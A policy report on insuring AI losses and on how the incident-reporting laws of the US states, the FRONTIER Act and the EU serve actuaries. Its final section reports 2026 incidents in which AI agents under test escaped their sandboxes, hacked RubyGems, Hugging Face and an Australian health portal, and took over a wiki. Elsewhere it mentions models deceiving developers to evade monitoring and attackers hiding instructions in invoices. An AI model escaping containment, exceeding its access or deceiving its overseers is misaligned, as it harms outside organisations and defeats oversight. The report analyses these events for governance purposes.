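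Jia and colleagues were more hopeful about frequency, which is hard to estimate now because data is limited and uses vary greatly. They expect AI to cause enough losses in the medium term, though they call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. CSIS lists frequency, instead of average loss, among the criteria that AI fails outright, which makes the shortage of data look more fundamental than Jia and colleagues judged it to be. Time alone will not close the gap in knowledge, because an insurer with thousands of past claims may still be unable to see how well a new customer controls its AI.

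For the same report, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who made or influenced their companies' insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their companies all used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years. About 35 per cent said the technology had given their company inaccurate or misleading information. Insurers cannot calculate a loss rate from that figure, because it does not show how often the errors occurred or what they cost.

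More than 90 per cent wanted insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Yet more than 60 per cent of the medium-sized and large companies believed their existing policies already covered it. Some of them may be right because of silent coverage, but they may lose that coverage at the next renewal.

Companies that used generative AI heavily or had suffered severe failures were the most interested in buying AI insurance. Economists call this adverse selection, and it would distort a loss history as well as the market. If the first buyers have twice as many failures as other companies, an insurer that applied their claims record to everyone would charge the others twice what it should.

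Insurers' own views are no better grounded in data. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed opinion in mid-2025 because the market had no underwriting or claims data on AI. According to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*, the 144 respondents worked for managing agents, the firms that run the market's insurance syndicates, and 94 per cent were underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and on what terms. They judged how plausible and costly various AI losses would be. *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) gives the results for four kinds of insurance. Respondents expected the greatest impact in professional indemnity, in cases where AI gives a client bad advice.

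Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions about different companies, and underwriters may have turned away the worst-run businesses, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this screening explains the whole gap. With a shared loss record, underwriters could check whether their customers do have fewer losses.

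### From CAD 812 to $1.5 billion

Publicly known losses vary enormously. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay CAD 812, or about $600, to a passenger its chatbot had misled about refunds. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. The table shows these and some cases in between.

| Case | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | CAD 812 | Award to one passenger, with interest and fees |
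| Deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup | $25 million | Money that criminals stole with the help of AI-generated video |
| Solar company's suit against Google | Tens of millions of dollars | Business that the company says it lost |
| Wrongful-death suits | Millions or tens of millions of dollars each | Possible settlements, as Trout and colleagues forecast them |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | Payment to a large group of copyright holders |

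Treating these amounts as draws from one distribution would be a mistake. Suppose a database held 9,999 awards like Air Canada's and one settlement like Anthropic's. The average loss would be about $150,000, and the settlement would account for over 99 per cent of it. An insurer would learn nothing useful about chatbots or copyright from that average.

The amounts also measure different things. A tribunal's award is a final cost, a plaintiff's claim may end in no payment, and a forecast is an opinion. Arup lost its money to criminals who used AI as a tool, so its loss is weak evidence of how often a company's own AI system will fail.

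It is also unclear how many losses each case contains. Anthropic's settlement came to roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. An analyst could record this as one loss of $1.5 billion or half a million losses of $3,000, which would produce very different loss distributions. Insurance contracts contain clauses that define when related losses count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues expect similar disputes over AI, for example when one faulty dataset causes many separate hallucinations.

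The size of the losses also depends on different factors. Air Canada's risk rises with the number of conversations its chatbot has. Anthropic's liability came from how it had obtained books, and would not have been smaller if fewer people had used the model. A useful loss history would need separate records for categories such as wrong advice, fraud, copyright and physical injury, each with its own exposure base. There are far too few public cases to price most of these categories.

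### What the public databases count

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers build largely from press coverage. By 13 October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also works from news coverage and uses software to find and group the articles.

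Grouping reports by incident matters because one event can produce dozens of articles. The AI Incident Database averages 4.4 reports per incident, but about 7.5 for the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied and 3.8 for deepfakes. Counting reports would therefore give the average self-driving incident about twice the weight of a deepfake incident. Lawsuits can also be double-counted. When Trout and colleagues checked the 415 entries in George Washington University's database of AI litigation, they found four disputes that appeared twice, including a defamation claim against OpenAI with separate entries for a state and a federal court.

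The definition of an AI case affects a database's total far more than four duplicates do. After removing the duplicates and the cases about older kinds of AI, Trout and colleagues had 173 suits filed between 2023 and 2025. Elsewhere in the same report, they cite a count of about 800 AI suits by American consumers in 2025 alone.

Press coverage is a poor guide to how often something happens. Abraham and colleagues checked this with self-driving cars, because companies testing them on California's roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Between 2019 and early 2025, the AI Incident Database, which draws on press coverage, added at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Shifting one series by up to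 six months to allow for slow reporting never produced a statistically significant correlation.

They then used each source to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion or a persistent but controlled problem. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 10 per cent. This is a very poor result for the database, which Sean McGregor, one of the paper's authors, founded. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because part of the disagreement comes from counting different events. The database includes incidents outside California and crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, while the state's records include collisions too minor to make the news.

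The press databases also lack a measure of how much AI is used, which California's mileage figures provide for self-driving cars. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage. Most kinds of AI have no comparable record of use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on the software site GitHub.

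Press-based databases are still useful for discovering that a kind of harm exists and how it came about. Abraham and colleagues could tell from the individual reports when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped. The databases are much less suitable for measuring trends, although readers use them that way. In 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study".

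### Counting incidents against use

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tried to supply the missing measure of use when it estimated that incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

To measure incidents, the company averaged four series. Two were generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database and lawsuits from the George Washington University collection. The other two came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and included banned accounts, moderation decisions and reports of child-abuse material. To measure use, it averaged ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on access to models. It counted business spending twice because the other four mostly reflect consumers. Where figures existed for 2023, it set that year's value to 1. By 2025 the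 incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen to about 0.2.

The company then recalculated the result without one or two of the series. With any single series left out, the 2025 ratio was between 11 and 31 per cent of its 2023 level, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The versions share most of their data, so they are not independent confirmations. The ratio rose sharply in the one version that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the developers' data for 2023. Even so, the result depends on having either press reports or lawsuits in the index.

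That is a serious weakness, because journalists and volunteer editors cannot cover 19 times as many incidents when AI use grows 19-fold. If actual incidents had grown as fast as use, but the share that reached the index had dropped from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500, the index would have shown the same 80 per cent fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing.

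The developers' figures have a different fault, because a company that gets better at detecting abuse will ban more accounts even if abuse is no more common, and many of the bans prevent harm. The only comparison within a single company showed a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 per cent.

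Several of Trout's co-authors also work for the company, which sells AI insurance, and others work for other insurers and brokers. They have an interest in showing that AI is becoming safer to insure, although they published the version that suggested the opposite and discuss the index's faults at length. Use has probably grown faster than publicly visible incidents. The index cannot show how much safer each use has become, and it has no data on the size of losses.

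### What a mandatory report could add

A legal duty to report would capture events that never become news, as California's collision rule does. It could also make reports comparable. Trout and colleagues want an incident database to record the type of system and its version, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the cause and any technical logs. With those details, a regulator could separate copyright disputes from cases of bad advice and recognise when several companies were reporting the same fault. The regulator would still need figures on how much the systems are used, which incident reports do not normally contain. Insurers would benefit only if the regulator shared the data, at least in anonymous form.

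A company cannot report a failure it has not noticed, even if the law requires reporting. A developer may also know that its model gave a dangerous answer but not whether anyone acted on it.

The cost of an incident is harder to obtain than the fact that it happened. A company can report within days that its chatbot gave harmful medical advice, but a court may take years to decide what the company owes. Using only finished cases would understate the average loss, because large claims tend to take longer. Suppose 60 of 100 incidents have closed at an average of $20,000, and the other 40 will eventually cost $500,000 each. The average across all 100 is then $212,000, more than ten times the average for the finished cases.

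Early cost estimates would help, but a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to estimate low, since the plaintiff might use the figure in court. Insurers set money aside when a claim arrives and revise the amount until the claim closes. A reporting law could likewise require companies to update their estimate for each incident and report the final cost, including for confidential settlements. Even then, a regulator would have a count of incidents several years before it had a reliable average cost.

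## How are incident reporting duties designed?

Legislators wrote the existing reporting laws for advanced AI mainly to give authorities early warning of dangerous events. The laws therefore do not require much of the information a regulator would need to set charges, including what an incident cost.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicines and dams. It finds that few systems serve both of the usual goals, which are learning how to prevent accidents and holding someone responsible for them. These goals conflict because companies volunteer very little information if they expect to be fined for what they admit.

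Wei and Heim list insurance pricing among the uses of incident data. Pricing requires a full loss history and a measure of how much the systems are used, whereas an engineer can learn a lot from one well-documented near miss and a prosecutor needs only one violation.

### The laws as they stood in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed incident reporting laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, also takes effect in January 2027.

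The European Union's AI Act contains two separate incident reporting duties. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, which in practice delays Article 73 too.

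The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The table compares it with the laws already passed.

| Law or bill | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force |
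| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU Article 55 with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
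| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Set by each member state | Postponed in practice |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post | $1 million per violation per day | Bill in committee |

The California, Illinois and federal texts also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

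The FRONTIER Act may change substantially before Congress votes on it. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new incident reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version that would not preempt more protective state laws, but its full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

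Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI providers to report illegal content. Because this duty depends on what a model produces rather than on harm, the reports give insurers little information about losses.

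### Who has to report

The American laws apply to frontier developers almost regardless of where they are based. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

These developers are probably the right companies to ask about catastrophic risks, because they hold the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), run the most capable models internally before release, and are easy for a regulator to count. They are often the wrong ones to ask about everyday losses, though. When a bank's AI agent quotes the wrong fees, the bank is more likely than the developer to find out, but none of the American laws requires the bank to report anything.

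The EU rules for high-risk systems require a business using such a system to tell the provider and the authorities when it discovers a serious incident. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act instead invite the public to send in reports. The authorities must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

Reports from additional groups can fill gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study of one emergency department in which staff identified most incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers found others. They also cite a study of aircraft hitting wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the federal database and added details to another 7 per cent that duplicated reports from other sources.

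Duplicate reports would distort pricing unless the authorities could recognise them. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois. If the FRONTIER Act passed and left the state duties in place, the Commerce Department could receive a fourth report. An analyst who added up the states' totals would count one incident several times. A shared incident number or a single federal collection point would solve this. Illinois has partly allowed for federal collection, since it will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even one that requires no report to Illinois.

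### What counts as an incident

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both define a critical safety incident by four nearly identical kinds of event, but Illinois adds a condition to two of them.

| Event | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
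| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Always | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

California's definition has the same conditions as Illinois's. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, the Illinois act would require the developer to report the theft only if somebody died or was hurt as a result. The thief may use the model in secret for years, so the developer might never learn of such harm. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself within 72 hours, and the EU Code allows five days.

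"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and in which the model gave expert help with a weapon, carried out an attack or crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. If an AI agent accidentally destroyed business records worth $900 million and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would require a report only if the accident counted as a loss of control.

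The bill does not define loss of control. One developer might report every time a model escapes its isolated test environment, while another might report only if it could not shut the model down. If each had 12 escapes in a year and no trouble shutting its models down, the first would file 12 reports and the second none. If a regulator based charges on the number of reports, the more candid developer would pay more.

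Exclusions for testing can leave even larger gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only of incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent using its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill appears not to cover the breach that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test of an unreleased model and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

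The EU definition of a serious incident is broader than the American ones. It includes a single death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. The broader definition would give actuaries more cases to work with, including some minor enough to happen repeatedly.

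Even the FRONTIER Act's wider triggers would produce few reports by actuarial standards. If five developers together filed 20 reports a year, they would take 54 years to reach the 1,082 needed for full credibility.

### When the report is due

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act start the clock when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Code of Practice varies the deadline with the event:

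- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Speed matters much more to an official who may have to warn hospitals or power companies than to an actuary. If a report loses half its value every four months, it loses about 2 per cent in 72 hours and 8 per cent in 15 days. The better information in a later report could easily make up for that loss, since a developer may not know after three days what went wrong or who was affected.

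A quick first report followed by mandatory updates is best for pricing. Illinois lets developers amend their reports but does not require them to, and the FRONTIER Act does much the same. The Code of Practice requires companies to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code's approach would record the cause far more reliably, but it would still miss the cost of any incident that ends in a long lawsuit.

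### What the report must contain

An Illinois report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The state's reporting form will also have a field for whether the incident involved a model the developer was using internally. A developer could meet these requirements in two or three sentences. The FRONTIER Act would require similar information, but it would also allow the Under Secretary to require more by regulation, so the Commerce Department could add fields without new legislation.

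Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, recommend that incident reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, who suffered it, technical data about the system and the circumstances in which it failed. They had earlier proposed that government, industry and nonprofits use one reporting standard, which would let an analyst combine a developer's report of a fault with a hospital's report of the injury it caused.

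*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. The first is the system itself, including its training data. The second is the context the agent was working in, such as a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker. The third is errors in the agent's own reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used.

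The distinction affects prices as well as repairs. Suppose an agent pays a false invoice for $200,000. If an attacker hid instructions in the invoice, every company whose agents read invoices from strangers may face the same risk. If the agent's owner had mistakenly given it unlimited spending authority, the loss is better evidence of that owner's risk than of anyone else's. A short description of the payment would probably not show which had happened.

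The next table lists the fields that a pricing dataset would need and shows whether each set of rules requires them. Article 73 is not in the table because it leaves the form of the report to guidance from the European Commission.

| Field | Why an actuary needs it | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | To give older incidents less weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
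| Model involved | To separate old models from current ones | No | No | Yes |
| Kind of harm and who suffered it | To keep different risks apart | No | No | Yes |
| Cost | To estimate severity | No | No | No |
| Cause and any failed safeguards | To predict who else is at risk | No | No | Yes |
| Relevant inputs and outputs | To check the stated cause | No | No | Yes, as a description |
| Related near misses | To estimate how often rarer events might occur | No | No | Yes, if the company found a pattern |
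| Updates until the case closes | To correct early estimates | Optional | Optional | Until the company resolves the incident |
| Amount of use | To turn a count into a rate | No | No | No |
| Shared incident number | To remove duplicates | No | No | No |

The Code of Practice comes much closer than the American laws to what an actuary would want. Its main weakness is that companies can choose not to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, although Article 55 still binds those that refuse. Even perfect reports under the Code would lack costs and a measure of use, so an actuary could not calculate an average loss or a loss rate from them.

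Legislators could require usage figures on a regular schedule instead of with each incident report. Under both Illinois's act and the FRONTIER Act, large developers must send the authorities a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, and usage figures could be due at the same time. This would add little work, because developers already measure use to bill their customers.

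Costs would be harder to add, because the developer often does not know them. A regulator would have to collect the final figure from whoever paid, who may be a customer or an insurer.

### Who can investigate

Developers' reports may be incomplete or wrong, so their value depends partly on whether anyone can check them. The Illinois General Assembly directed the emergency management agency and the attorney general to review the reports but gave them no new power to demand logs or interview engineers. From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors every year to check whether they comply with the act's section on safety frameworks, which covers how developers identify and respond to incidents. The duty to report is in another section, so the audits need not check whether developers reported everything they should have.

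The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed private assessor with access to their records, staff and systems. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, which would give the government an expert reconstruction of some of the most important incidents. The mechanism is weaker for smaller frontier developers, because the bill's reporting section relies on what they choose to send.

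In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate incidents. They must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This protects evidence they might otherwise destroy by accident when they release a fix.

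Another option is to have incidents investigated by a body that cannot punish anyone. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill from Representative Morgan Luttrell, would create a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no enforcement powers, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Because it would investigate only major cyber incidents, and each only after a majority vote, it could explain a few severe losses but not supply a loss history.

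### What outsiders can see

Insurers and researchers will see very little of what developers report. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only "anonymized and aggregated" information. California does much the same. Because there are only a handful of developers and perhaps a few incidents a year, officials may have to remove almost every detail to keep companies anonymous. An insurer might learn that four incidents occurred and that two involved deception, which would not help it set a premium.

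The summaries will also arrive late. Illinois's first summary is due by January 2029, two years after reporting begins. If a report's relevance halves every four months, a report from January 2027 would have lost over 98 per cent of its relevance by then. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual summary for Congress and the president from January 2028.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how someone stole model weights could help others do the same. But most of the fields in the table above pose no such danger. A regulator could let approved actuaries use the individual records under a duty of confidentiality, and publish totals every three months. If the government alone were to set charges, it could use the reports without publishing them, but developers then could not check the figures behind their bills.

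### Why a company might stay silent

The penalty for failing to report has to outweigh the cost of reporting, which includes the risk that a report will help someone sue. Let *q* be the chance that the authorities discover an unreported incident, *F* the penalty, and *D* the extra damages a company expects to pay if it reports. A company that cares only about money will report if *qF* is greater than *D*.

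Suppose that a frontier model injures people after its developer loses control of it, and that the victims could claim $50 million. The developer believes that reporting the incident would raise their chance of winning by 10 percentage points, so *D* is $5 million. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. If the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the incident on their own, the expected penalty for not reporting is at most $100,000, so the developer stays silent. It would do so even if it were certain to be caught, because $1 million is less than $5 million.

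The FRONTIER Act's penalty is much stronger because it grows by up to $1 million a day. With the same 10 per cent chance of discovery, failing to report costs more than reporting once the developer expects the violation to last more than 50 days. The EU's fine can be larger still. For a company with $20 billion of turnover, a fine of 3 per cent is $600 million, so a 10 per cent chance of the full fine has an expected cost of $60 million. These are maximum penalties, and courts and regulators often impose less.

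Illinois requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California has the same gap. A well-funded start-up with no product on sale could train a frontier model, lose control of it and fail to report the incident without risking the penalty. The FRONTIER Act would apply its penalty to every frontier developer.

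Fear of lawsuits distorts the data as well as reducing it. A near miss has no victim to sue, so *D* is small, while an expensive accident gives a company the most reason to hide what it knows. Suppose 90 incidents cost $100,000 each and ten cost $10 million each, for a total of $109 million. If companies reported all the small ones but only half of the large ones, the regulator would learn of 95 per cent of the incidents but only $59 million, or 54 per cent, of the losses.

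The largest disasters would be hard to hide, since 50 deaths attract attention even if no one reports them. A developer is most tempted not to report an incident when outsiders can see the harm but only the developer's logs show that its model was responsible.

The comparison also depends on the liability rule. A report that helps a plaintiff prove carelessness matters less under strict liability. But the plaintiff must still show that the model caused the harm, and the report may be the best evidence that it did. Strict liability would therefore make companies more willing to report some incidents and less willing to report others.

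Collecting reports first and setting charges later gives developers another reason not to report incidents. If the government will base each developer's charge on its own record, every report may increase that developer's future charge. If the government instead spreads the cost across five equal developers, a report raises the reporting developer's charge by only a fifth as much, but a careful developer also gains less from having fewer incidents. Both arrangements still require a way to find incidents that companies have hidden.

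### Protecting companies that report

The simplest protection is confidentiality. Illinois's exemption stops journalists and potential plaintiffs from obtaining a report through a public records request. It does not by itself stop a plaintiff who has already sued from asking the developer for a copy. The attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act, still receives every report.

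The FRONTIER Act protects incident reports less clearly. It allows only officials who need the reports to see them, but its explicit exemption from the federal freedom of information law covers only the private assessors' reports and related material. A developer might have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports, so a developer that reported to the Commerce Department might be informing up to 50 state prosecutors.

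A stronger protection is to bar the use of reports in court. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which prevents plaintiffs from obtaining reports filed under it in a lawsuit or using them as evidence. The underlying facts and records remain available. If confidentiality and such a bar reduced the effect of a report in the example above from 10 percentage points to 0.1, *D* would fall to $50,000, and Illinois's $1 million penalty would be enough to make reporting worthwhile.

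Keeping incident reports out of court puts victims at a disadvantage. A report may be the clearest account of what happened, and without it they would have to reconstruct events from logs that only experts can interpret. Some may never sue because they do not know that an AI system was involved. A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the developer to preserve its logs and to notify anyone it knows its model has injured, while still keeping the report out of court. Notification would raise *D* again, but victims would know that they might have a claim.

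A safe harbour goes further by limiting the liability itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February as SB 3444, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had published both could therefore cause a disaster through carelessness and owe its victims nothing. According to the bill's official synopsis, the documents would be published beforehand, so the safe harbour would not necessarily produce any incident data.

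A narrower safe harbour could protect a company only from regulatory fines, and only for violations it reported promptly. Victims would keep their claims, and the government would give up some fines that it might never have collected. This would not help much with the $5 million of extra damages in the example, but it would remove the separate worry that a report might expose the company to a fine for breaking its own safety rules. Illinois punishes such violations under the same section as a failure to report.

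SB 315 takes none of these further steps. It expressly preserves all of victims' existing rights and remedies but gives them no new right to sue.

### Employees who know

Whistleblower protection raises the chance that an unreported incident will be discovered. Illinois forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities about violations of the act, including failures to report an incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send the employee monthly updates on their response. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who learned of an incident from the logs might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

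If these protections raised *q* from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected penalty in the example would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. That is still far below $5 million, so whistleblowers could not make up for Illinois's low penalties unless the report also had some protection in court. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty, the same increase would cut the time before silence costs more than reporting from 50 days to ten.

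The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes employee whistleblower protections in the federal draft from which the FRONTIER Act was developed, but the bill as introduced has none. An employee could report a hidden incident to the Under Secretary through the bill's public reporting channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. Of all the remedies, whistleblower protection has the fewest drawbacks for victims and the public, since it takes away nobody's claim and keeps no information secret.

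## What did the incidents of 2026 show about these duties?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, usually while the companies were training or testing them. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state reporting laws in force at the time, and state officials said it did not require a report of the best-known break-in. Most public information about these incidents comes from victims, outside researchers and companies that chose to disclose them.

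### Four incidents at OpenAI

In May, OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days. The agents were collecting documents that anyone could have downloaded directly from British government websites. They also tried to steal keys that would have let them publish software from other people's accounts, though RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded.

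A member of RubyGems' security team announced the attack on 12 May. Nobody publicly linked it to OpenAI until 11 September, when researchers from a nonprofit called the Nightingale Collective did so and the company confirmed it, CNA reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The researchers said they understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the same group had recently revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-known German wiki in May and used it as a message board.

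On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into the system behind an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. It opened public and non-public files (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The site held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records (Hindustan Times, *Australia says OpenAI agent breached Medicare health data portal*). OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox (TechRadar, *This situation is obviously unacceptable*). The government's own security systems had not detected the breach.

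In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion, which it announced on the 16th. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. About 700 agents took part. KQED reported at the time that it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data from Hugging Face.

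| Incident | Who connected it to OpenAI | How long before the victim or the public knew | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | About four months | Four days without new accounts |
| German wiki, May | Outside researchers | More than three months | Agents took over the site |
| Australian health portal, June | OpenAI | 84 days | Access to non-public files |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, after the victim announced the attack | Days | Access to internal systems |

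### Disclosures by other organisations

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of these incidents triggered SB 53. In early September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its agents entering someone else's systems without permission. Google and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also made disclosures during the year.

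These later disclosures are evidence that a developer that has reported no incidents may still have had some. When the Hugging Face case became public, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and warned that other companies might have had similar events. An insurer who took Meta's silence in July to mean that it had had no incidents would soon have had to revise that view. By November, the office of California's governor referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and attacked outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

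### Did any law require a report?

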